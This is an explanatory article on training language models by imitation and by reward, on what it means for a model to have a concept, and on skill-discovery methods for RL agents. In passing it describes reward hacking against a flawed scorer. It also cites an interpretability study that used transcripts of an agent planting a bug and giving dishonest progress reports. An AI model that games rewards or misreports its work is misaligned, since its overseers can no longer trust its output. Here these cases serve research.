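# Unsupervised reinforcement learning and concept learning in language models

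## Training a language model by imitation and by reward

Unsupervised reinforcement learning methods train a model on rewards that need no human labels. For a language model, the reward can come from the model's own confidence, from agreement among several of its answers, or from a check against ordinary text. Researchers use these methods when correct answers are scarce or expensive to collect. People sometimes confuse them with training a model to predict many written descriptions of the same thing, which also needs no answer key but involves no reward. Either kind of training may teach the model a concept, meaning a distinction it can apply to cases outside its training, or only a tendency to produce certain words. Which of these the model learns depends partly on what happens during a single training step.

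### Tokens and pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word. "Jumps" might be one token or two, "jump" and "s". *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given some text, this model outputs 32,000 numbers, one for each token, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. To write, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model's policy is the model itself.

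Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. If the text contains "The quick brown fox jumps", a training step adjusts the model's parameters to make "jumps" more probable after "fox", and does the same at every other position. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right token at each position. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is tiny. A model that gave equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would give a particular nine-token sentence a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴¹. Developers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum of manageable numbers (about −10.4 per token in this case).

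A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. In the RLHF Book, a textbook on training models with human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might continue with more questions about capitals, since lists of questions are common on the web. Further training, by imitation or by reward, changes this behaviour.

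### A step of imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further to predict given text, token by token. The developer minimises this quantity, averaged over the training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the given response, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. As Patel points out, this is the pretraining loss again, on a smaller and better dataset. In practice, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to respond rather than to predict users' questions, and they use a lower learning rate. According to the RLHF Book, OLMo 2, an openly documented model, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

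For example, a model might be trained on the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" with the given response "102", where each number is treated as one token for simplicity. The model starts with a probability of 25% on 102, 50% on 96 and 25% on 112, so the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The training software works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. If this step raises the probability of 102 to 30%, the loss falls to 1.20, and the combined probability of the other two answers falls from 75% to 70%.

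In this step, the software fed the model the response from the training file and computed the probability the model assigned to it. The model did not generate an answer itself. If the training file had contained "96", the same step would have made "96" more probable.

### A step of reward

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, set the basic objective beside that of SFT: where SFT minimises the negative log-probability of given text, RL maximises the expected reward of what the model itself generates. For language models, developers commonly subtract a penalty:

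$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is a rollout, an output sampled from the current model, rather than a text from a file as in SFT. The function $r$ scores the rollout.

The second term penalizes the trained model for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the trained model's own outputs, so it is large when the trained model often produces outputs to which the starting model gave a probability near zero. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from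 $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to increase its reward.

The penalty is needed because scores are imperfect. Patel describes a scoring model whose training data contained only good responses, some better formatted than others. Such a model learns to score formatting and may give high scores to well-formatted nonsense. Training a language model on those scores without the penalty would produce more of that nonsense. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but performance on the intended task does not.

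Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for optimising this objective. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and used it to train R1-Zero, one of the models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One step on the arithmetic prompt runs as follows.

The software samples a group of answers, say four: 102, 96, 96 and 112. It then scores them. With an answer key, 102 earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. Next it compares each reward with the group, which gives every rollout a number called its advantage:

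$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If an answer has many tokens, each token gets the advantage of the whole rollout. Patel presents a variant that removes some biases of the original by not dividing by the standard deviation, which would give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25.

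The last part is the update. For each rollout the software compares its probability under the model being updated with its probability under the version that produced the sample. Call this ratio $\rho_i$. The update raises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \hat{D}_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\hat{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence. All the ratios start at 1. Making 102 more probable raises the expression, because its advantage is positive, and making 96 or 112 less probable raises it too. The clip removes any further gain once a ratio has moved too far, so that four samples cannot swing the model wildly. How tight to make it is a matter of judgement. In the first RL stage for R1, the successor of R1-Zero, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which means that a correct answer's probability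 could grow elevenfold before the clip had any effect.

The penalty can also be weak. DeepSeek estimates the divergence for a rollout as $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, which is zero when the two models agree. If training doubled the probability of 102 from 25% to 50%, the estimate would be 0.19. With R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001, the penalty would be about 0.0002, compared with an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model being trained, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement.

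GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the expected reward. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and GRPO avoids needing it by using the group's average reward as the baseline. In DeepSeek's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close to it after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it uses fewer computing resources and is more convenient.

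On this prompt, the imitation step and the reward step push the model in the same direction, but SFT works even if the model would almost never say 102, while GRPO can only reward an answer that turns up in the sample. With a 25% chance per draw, four draws miss 102 about 32% of the time, and then every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The advantages are also 0 when all four answers are right. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, such a group contributes no gradient apart from the KL term, so the model learns nothing from questions that are far too hard or far too easy for it. A larger group reduces the chance of missing 102, to about 1% with the 16 draws DeepSeek used.

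DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a reward of this sort. For mathematics, the reward was 1 when the final answer matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for using the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reference answers contained no reasoning, so the model generated its own, which could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

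### Two questions inside the word "unsupervised"

Methods for training language models differ in whether the model imitates given text or receives a reward for its own output, and in whether anyone supplied correct answers. All four combinations exist. The term "unsupervised" suggests only the second difference, between training with labels and training without them.

| | Someone supplied correct answers | Nobody supplied correct answers |
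|---|---|---|
| **The model imitates given text** | SFT on answers | Text prediction on descriptions |
| **The model receives a reward for its own output** | RL with checked answers | Unsupervised RL |

The arithmetic example fits in all four cells. SFT on answers is the imitation step above, with "102" in the training file. Text prediction on descriptions might use a passage explaining that multiplying a number by six means adding six copies of it together. The model learns to predict each token of the passage, and no part is marked as the correct answer to a question. Pretraining also belongs in this cell. RL with checked answers is the GRPO step, with its answer key.

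Unsupervised RL can use the same algorithm without the answer key. One possible reward gives 1 to the most common answer in the group and 0 to the rest. The four samples were 102, 96, 96 and 112, so the two 96s now earn the reward. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for each 96 and −1 for 102 and 112. Training now makes 96 more probable, even though it is wrong. The method depends on the majority answer often being right.

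In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and a scoring model learns to predict their preferences. The method is not unsupervised, because the reward depends on human judgements even though nobody writes out a correct answer. A reward from a program that checks answers by rule needs no human labels. For example, Jin and colleagues used a card game in which the model must combine four numbers, each used once, to make 24. For 5, 4, 10 and 7, one solution is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. A few lines of code can verify any proposed solution without a stored one.

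The term "supervised fine-tuning" can also be confusing. "Supervised" means that the loss compares the model's prediction with a given target. The target can be an expert's answer or a page of raw text, and the update is computed the same way for both. A developer can therefore do supervised fine-tuning on unlabelled data, and the lack of labels does not make it reinforcement learning (RL). The RLHF Book defines RL by an agent that takes actions sampled from a policy to maximise a reward. Training a model to predict the text of descriptions involves no sampled actions and no reward. The same is true of RLLM, a method that has "reinforcement learning" in its name but trains by predicting text.

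Patel derives REINFORCE, one of the simplest RL algorithms, by multiplying the SFT loss of each sampled text by its reward. SFT therefore looks like RL with a reward of 1 for every text in the file, but it differs in two ways. A reward that is always 1 doesn't separate better outputs from worse ones, and because the texts come from a file and not from the model, the model's own mistakes are never scored. The GRPO step lowered the probability of 96 because the model had generated it and it was wrong, while the imitation step lowered it only as a result of raising the probability of 102.

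In rejection sampling, the model generates several responses to a prompt, a person or a scoring model picks the best, and the developer runs SFT on that response. The update is pure imitation, but the procedure as a whole fits the broad definition of RL because the model wrote the responses and is trained only on the one judged best. Because the procedure discards the other responses, as Patel observes, it gives the model no direct signal about what to avoid.

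Finished models are usually trained with a mix of these methods, which makes it hard to credit a result to any one of them. To build R1, DeepSeek first ran SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It made these examples by taking R1-Zero's outputs, keeping those with correct final answers, and having people and another model rewrite them. The new model was therefore imitating text that training by reward had helped produce. After this stage it scored 71.7% on a test of instruction-following, against 46.6% for R1-Zero, but only 59.0% on AIME 2024, where R1-Zero had reached 77.9%. DeepSeek attributed the lower AIME score to the small size of the dataset. A round of RL then raised the AIME score to 74.0% and left instruction-following almost unchanged at 72.0%.

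## What it means for a model to have a concept

The loss and the reward measure how a model's outputs change during training. They don't show whether the model has learned a concept, partly because "having a concept" can mean several things. For example, a model may know the word "haiku" well enough to use it where a person would. It may recite a description, such as "a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables". It may reason with the concept, such as by inferring that adding a syllable to the first line of a haiku breaks the form. It may also encode the concept internally, so that its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, differ consistently between haikus and other poems.

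A model can define a concept correctly without being able to use it reliably. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time both at producing an example under given constraints and at editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. When asked whether an example fitted, they answered a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions incorrectly (a failure rate of 0.55 on the paper's scale, where 1 means guessing). GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that broke it, and then correctly judged that its own lines did not rhyme.

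The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. Still, the experiment shows that correctly defining a concept is weak evidence that a model can use it competently. DeepSeek's R1, one of the seven, failed 52% of the editing tasks, tied for the highest failure rate, even though it was trained with RL on checked answers.

### Learning "dog" from a few examples

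Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. In *Natural Latents*, a mathematical paper on when two minds can share concepts, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) infer from this that babies must have almost entirely worked out what a word could refer to before they hear it.

A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. A rule for identifying which images contain a dog must give a yes or a no for each one, and a labelled example gives the answer for only one. A learner with no prior expectations would therefore need a label for every possible image. Five labels can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 candidate rules, so if a child learns the rule from five, the child must have started with a very short list of candidates that already included something close to "dog".

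Wentworth and Lorell attribute the list to unsupervised learning, in which people look at the world and notice which properties go together. A child who already recognises animals, legs and fur needs only a few more distinctions to pick out dogs. But evolution also gave children brains suited to picking out objects, and the counting argument cannot separate its contribution from that of learning.

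In language models, the nearest counterpart to this learning is pretraining on raw text. If the argument carries over, a few fine-tuning examples could attach a new name to a distinction the model already makes, which is much easier than creating the distinction.

### Natural latents

For language to work, people who have seen different dogs must arrive at roughly the same concept of a dog. Wentworth and Lorell give a mathematical condition for this kind of agreement. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model of the world uses to explain observations. A natural latent over several parts of the world contains all the information the parts give about each other, and nothing else.

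Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium, divided into well-separated chunks. You can work out the temperature from any one chunk. Once you know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give you no more information about those in another. For dogs, the parts could be large random groups of dogs. You can learn what dogs are generally like from any one group, and once you know that, one group gives you no more information about the next. Single dogs would not work as parts, because any particular dog might have three legs.

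Formally, let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the parts and $\Lambda$ the latent. Then $\Lambda$ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Mediation means that the parts are independent once $\Lambda$ is fixed. In the second condition, the conditional entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing one part, so redundancy means that each part alone determines $\Lambda$. Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, so the entropy only has to be below some small $\varepsilon$, as does the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one that mediation describes.

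The central theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. The mediator accounts for all the information that two parts share, and this includes the redundant variable because each part alone reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority side is nearly redundant because it differs between the two batches only about 2% of the time. The theorem implies that the bias must nearly determine the majority side, and it does unless the bias is very close to one half.

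The theorem also gives a condition for translating between two people's latents. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's determines it, whichever mediating latent he uses. Only a natural latent guarantees this. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, or he could use $X_2$. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, where a researcher has to match a model's internal variables with human concepts.

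However, natural latents do not always exist. If each batch in the coin example had a single flip, the two flips would disagree a third of the time, and neither would reveal much about the bias. Information can also be in how parts are arranged rather than in any single part. An atom from a dog could also have come from a cat, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. Choosing larger parts helps, but then much of the difficulty is in deciding which parts to use.

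There can also be too many natural latents. Grey three-legged dogs share everything that dogs share and a little more, and the two conditions do not determine which of these groupings a learner will acquire. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, by a reader otherwise sympathetic to the project, objects that the existing work has too few worked examples and connects the mathematics only loosely to the different kinds of concept.

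Applying the theorem to people and language models requires further assumptions. Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, but a child who has met dogs and a model that has read about them may not. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation could be very hard to compute. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. However, most of these networks learn from overlapping collections of human text and photographs, so the similarity may come from the shared data. The theory gives a good reason to expect some concepts to be easy to share, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has a given concept.

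### Testing what a model can do

Teachers rarely test every use of a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that testing only some uses works for people because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

They formalise this by treating an understanding of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each relevant string as valid or invalid, with $f^*$ as the correct one. A small set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if any human understanding that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ must equal $f^*$. A good definition often works as a keystone for people. It works for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people, and the failures above suggest they do not, so testing a model takes a wider range of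 questions.

An invented concept, like the invented facts in O'Neill and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, is useful because its name cannot have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Suppose a developer invents the word "dorrick" and runs SFT on hundreds of copies of the sentence "A dorrick is a container that opens only from the inside". The table shows a set of tests, with answers that a model might give if it had learned only to reproduce the sentence.

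| Test | Prompt | Correct answer | Possible answer from a model that only recites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting | What is a dorrick? | A container that opens only from the inside | A container that opens only from the inside |
| Recognising a new instance | A steel cabin has one bolt, on the inner side of its door, and no handle outside. Is it a dorrick? | Yes | No, it is a cabin |
| Rewording | Explain "dorrick" without using "inside" or "only" | People within can open it and people elsewhere cannot | A container that opens |
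| Applying | Mara puts her keys in an empty dorrick and shuts it. Can she open it again? | No, because nobody is in there to open it | Yes |
| Combining with other knowledge | Would a dorrick be a good room for a patient who often faints? | No, because staff could not get in | Yes, it is secure |
| Answering in reverse | What do you call a container that opens only from the inside? | A dorrick | A safe |

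SFT can produce this pattern because a model can bring the loss close to zero just by learning that "opens only from the inside" follows "A dorrick is a container that". This is enough to recite the definition. The loss does not directly train the model to answer the reverse question, where the name must follow the description, because that order never occurs in the training sentence. It also does not directly train the step from "opens only from the inside" to Mara's lost keys.

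The model might still pass every test, because it already has the words "container", "opens" and "inside" and may be able to connect the new name with what it can infer from them. A useful control is to ask the same questions with the description in place of the word: "Mara puts her keys in an empty container that opens only from the inside." If the model answers this version correctly and the "dorrick" version wrongly, it can do the reasoning but has not linked the name to that reasoning. If it fails both, its reasoning in general may be at fault.

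The test also has to account for guessing, because a model that answers yes to everything will get half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. A handful of correct answers therefore proves little. With 20 such questions, random guessing gives 15 or more correct answers about 2% of the time. The test cases should also be worded differently from the training sentence. Otherwise the model could answer by matching words, saying yes whenever a prompt contains "inside".

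### Reading a concept from activations

Behavioural tests leave open how the model produces its answers. To find out, researchers record activations. In the usual design of language model, each token has a vector of numbers that passes through the layers in turn, and each layer reads the vector and adds to it. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a concept from this vector. In the simplest case it computes

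$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters, and $\sigma$ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

To probe for the dorrick concept, a researcher would write several hundred short scenes, half with a container that opens only from the inside and half with some other container, and record the model's activations at the end of each. She would fit $w$ and $b$ on some of the scenes and test the probe on the rest, which should use different objects and wordings. Otherwise, the probe might detect only the word "bolt". She could then run the probe on sentences that contain "dorrick" without any description, to find out whether training linked the new name to the concept. Researchers have also used probing outside language models, to find chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself.

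A probe needs labels to train on, so it finds only what the researcher thought to look for. *Asking without Telling* (2020) partly avoids this by training a probe on a yes-or-no task while making it sort its inputs into subclasses that nobody has labelled. In BERT and ELMo, two early language models, some subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belonged to a person. Others, such as large and small numbers, were distinctions that the standard labels did not include.

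A sparse autoencoder needs no labels at all during training. It is a second network that turns each activation vector into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. This training takes a lot of compute. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, perhaps "containers" or "being locked in". The name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

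Neither method shows that the model uses what the researcher has found. The probe's weights are not part of the model, and they pick up anything in the activations that correlates with the concept, including by-products that no later layer uses. A mechanic can similarly estimate an engine's speed from its noise, although the noise does not drive the engine. To show that the model uses an encoding, the researcher has to change the encoding and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

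### Changing the encoding

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They looked for "verbalizable" encodings, those that make the model more likely to say a particular word at some point. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in an activation at layer $\ell$ would alter the final layer's activations at the same token and at later ones:

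$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The average covers token positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the activations. The researchers can then list the tokens whose directions are most active at any point.

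For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, coordinates of 5 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" would become 0.5 and 5. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts like this one, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

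Swapping animals worked about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "ant" direction already contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps would work at the same depth.

A concept should be reusable, so a more demanding test applies one change to many questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept "France" with "China" inside the model, it answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active along its direction. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, either because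 the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the directions for number words don't closely match how it encodes numbers.

In the experiments, the model did not always use an encoding that researchers could read. When Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, its encoding of "Spanish" was active whatever the task. After the researchers replaced this with "French", the model identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text, so it must have encoded the language in some other form too. A failed intervention therefore shows only that the behaviour does not depend on the encoding that was changed.

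A small part of a concept's encoding can have most of the effect on what the model reports. The researchers built a vector for each concept from the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and split it into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part held only 6–7% of the variance. Yet when the model had to think of something and name it, swapping that part brought the new item into its top five outputs 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder at equal strength. A probe could easily read the concept from the remainder, even though the remainder has little effect on what the model reports. The difference was smaller for two-step questions, where swapping the verbalizable parts changed the answer in 61% of trials and swapping the remainders changed it in 28%.

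These tools can also show what a round of training changed. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. This was SFT on text the model had written when shown a set of principles, so it involved no reward. They then tested the model without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one. The score for dishonest progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The directions for words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the fine-tuned model. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised its score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, removing them reversed only part of the improvement.

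The dorrick would need a similar experiment. The researcher would swap the direction for "opens only from the inside" with the one for "opens only from the outside". The model should then answer that Mara, who left her keys in an empty dorrick, can open it, and that someone shut alone in a dorrick cannot get out. The first answer changes from no to yes and the second from yes to no, so a general push towards "yes" could not produce both results. The answer to an unrelated question about Mara's keys should stay the same.

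The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, and a model would probably split the word "dorrick" into several tokens, so the researcher would need to extend the method or take a direction from a probe. Active words also don't each correspond to a separate concept. After reading only "shark" in a list, the model had "whale", "swimming" and "submarine" active as well. The lens typically finds about 25 active directions at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that many of these may be facets of a single object or scene.

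In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he and his collaborators reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He accepts that models store intermediate steps in a form that many later computations can use. He thinks it unlikely that a general "Frenchness" in the activations could explain the results without any real intermediate step. On some prompts in his replication, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there. He thinks these errors matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them.

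## Unsupervised reinforcement learning in agents without a set task

Researchers first developed unsupervised RL for agents that act in an environment, such as simulated robots or video game players. The agent observes the state of the environment (a robot's joint angles, say, or a camera image) and chooses an action, which leads to a new state. In ordinary RL, it also receives a reward for progress on a task, such as running fast. An agent trained this way usually learns little that helps it with other tasks.

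The original aim of unsupervised RL was to let an agent explore before anyone gives it a task. It might learn to balance, walk and represent its camera images compactly, so that later tasks take less training. Laskin and Yarats (2022), in *The unsupervised reinforcement learning benchmark*, compare this with the pretraining of language models, but point out that a language model learns from a fixed body of text, while an agent produces its own data by acting. A robot that never gets off the floor collects no data about walking, so an agent needs some reward that leads it to varied experience.

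In this field, "unsupervised" means the agent has no task reward. If a program gives a robot a point for reaching a target, researchers would still call the training supervised, even though it needs no human labels.

### Curiosity and coverage

One family of methods rewards curiosity, in the sense of prediction error. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains a second network $g$ to predict the encoding of the next state, $z_{t+1}$, from the current encoding $z_t$ and the action $a_t$. The agent's reward is the size of the mistake:

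$$r_t = \|g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2$$

When a robot arm first bumps into a ball, the network predicts the ball's movement badly and the reward is high. After many bumps the predictions improve and the reward falls, so the agent gets more reward by trying something else.

An agent rewarded for prediction error could earn reward indefinitely by watching a screen of random static, because static never becomes predictable. Disagreement trains several predictors and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. On static, the predictors should eventually agree on the average picture, so the reward disappears. Random Network Distillation (RND) trains a network to reproduce the output of another network whose random weights never change, and uses the error as the reward. The error is large for states unlike those the agent has visited. Because the target is a fixed function of the state, randomness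 in the outcome of an action adds no noise to it.

A second family of methods rewards coverage, meaning visiting as wide a range of states as possible. One of them, APT, compares the current state with a random sample of earlier ones and gives a higher reward the further the state is from its nearest neighbours in that sample.

Both families have trouble when there are too many states to cover. A robot with many joints has almost unlimited poses, so an agent can keep finding new ones while staying in the same place. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) found that such methods mostly produced chaotic movement. The methods failed to explore fully even with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state takes only 29 numbers to describe.

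### Rewarding an agent for recognisable skills

Skill discovery, the third family, trains one policy to behave in several different ways. The policy receives an extra input $z$, a number or vector that identifies the skill. The software picks a skill at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known method, usually called DIAYN, in *Diversity is All You Need*. They wanted the skill to determine which states the agent visits, so that an observer could work out the skill from the states.

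Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $S$, $A$ and $Z$ stand for states, actions and skills, and $H$ is entropy, DIAYN maximises

$$I(S;Z) + H[A \mid S] - I(A;Z \mid S)$$

The first term makes skills recognisable from states. The second encourages varied actions, and the third discourages skills that differ only in their actions, since an action with no effect on the world is invisible to an observer. Writing each mutual information as a difference of entropies gives

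$$\big(H[Z] - H[Z \mid S]\big) + H[A \mid S] - \big(H[A \mid S] - H[A \mid S,Z]\big) = H[Z] - H[Z \mid S] + H[A \mid S,Z]$$

The last term is larger when each skill acts more randomly, which the RL algorithm that Eysenbach and colleagues used already encourages. The other two terms become the reward. By definition, $H[Z]$ is the average of $-\log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of picking skill $z$, and $-H[Z \mid S]$ is the average of $\log p(z \mid s)$.

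Nobody can compute $p(z \mid s)$ exactly, so DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator $q(z \mid s)$, to guess the skill from the state. The average of $\log q(z \mid s)$ falls short of the average of $\log p(z \mid s)$ by a KL divergence, which is never negative. Replacing $p$ with $q$ therefore gives a lower bound on the objective, and raising the bound is a safe way to raise the objective itself. The reward at each step is

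$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Suppose there are four equally likely skills, so $p(z)$ is 1/4 and $-\log p(z)$ is log 4, or 1.39. If the discriminator identifies the right skill with certainty, $q$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent's reward is 1.39. If the discriminator cannot tell the skills apart and gives each a probability of 1/4, the two terms cancel and the reward is 0. A probability of 1/2 on the right skill gives a reward of 0.69. If the state is more typical of another skill and the discriminator gives the right one a probability of only 5%, the reward is −1.61.

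As the agent learns to reach states that reveal its skill, the discriminator gets better at identifying the skill from those states. On Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the learned skills included running forwards and backwards at various speeds, doing flips and falling over. Ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line. Some skills solved standard benchmark tasks, although identifying which ones still requires measuring the task reward.

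Eysenbach and colleagues then took the best skill for each of three robots and trained it further on the task reward. These agents learned faster than agents starting from random weights. The comparison doesn't count the pretraining steps, on the assumption that practice without a reward uses negligible resources or that many later tasks will benefit from the same pretraining. That may be reasonable in a simulator, but practice on a physical robot takes time and wears out parts.

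### Why a recognisable skill can be useless

A robot might learn four skills by leaning slightly forwards, backwards, left and right. If the discriminator can tell the four postures apart, each skill earns the full 1.39 per step. Four skills that walk a hundred metres in different directions earn no more, because the reward depends on whether the discriminator can tell skills apart, not on how different they are. The robot therefore has little incentive to learn to walk once it has learned to lean.

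Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this problem and made each skill act as randomly as possible to address it. A robot moving randomly could drift from one lean into another, so the skills have to differ more to stay recognisable. However, this pressure stops once the random movement no longer causes one skill to be confused with another. Park and colleagues report that methods based on mutual information often produce simple, static behaviours.

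Park and colleagues' own method, METRA, rewards distance. It learns a map $\phi$ from states to points in a small space, and each skill $z$ is a direction in that space. The reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z, \qquad \text{with } \|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\| \le 1 \text{ for neighbouring states}$$

The constraint limits the distance between two states on the map to the number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. If the robot needs three steps to lean forwards, its total reward for leaning is at most 3, however long it holds the pose. Walking to a place 200 steps away can earn up to 200.

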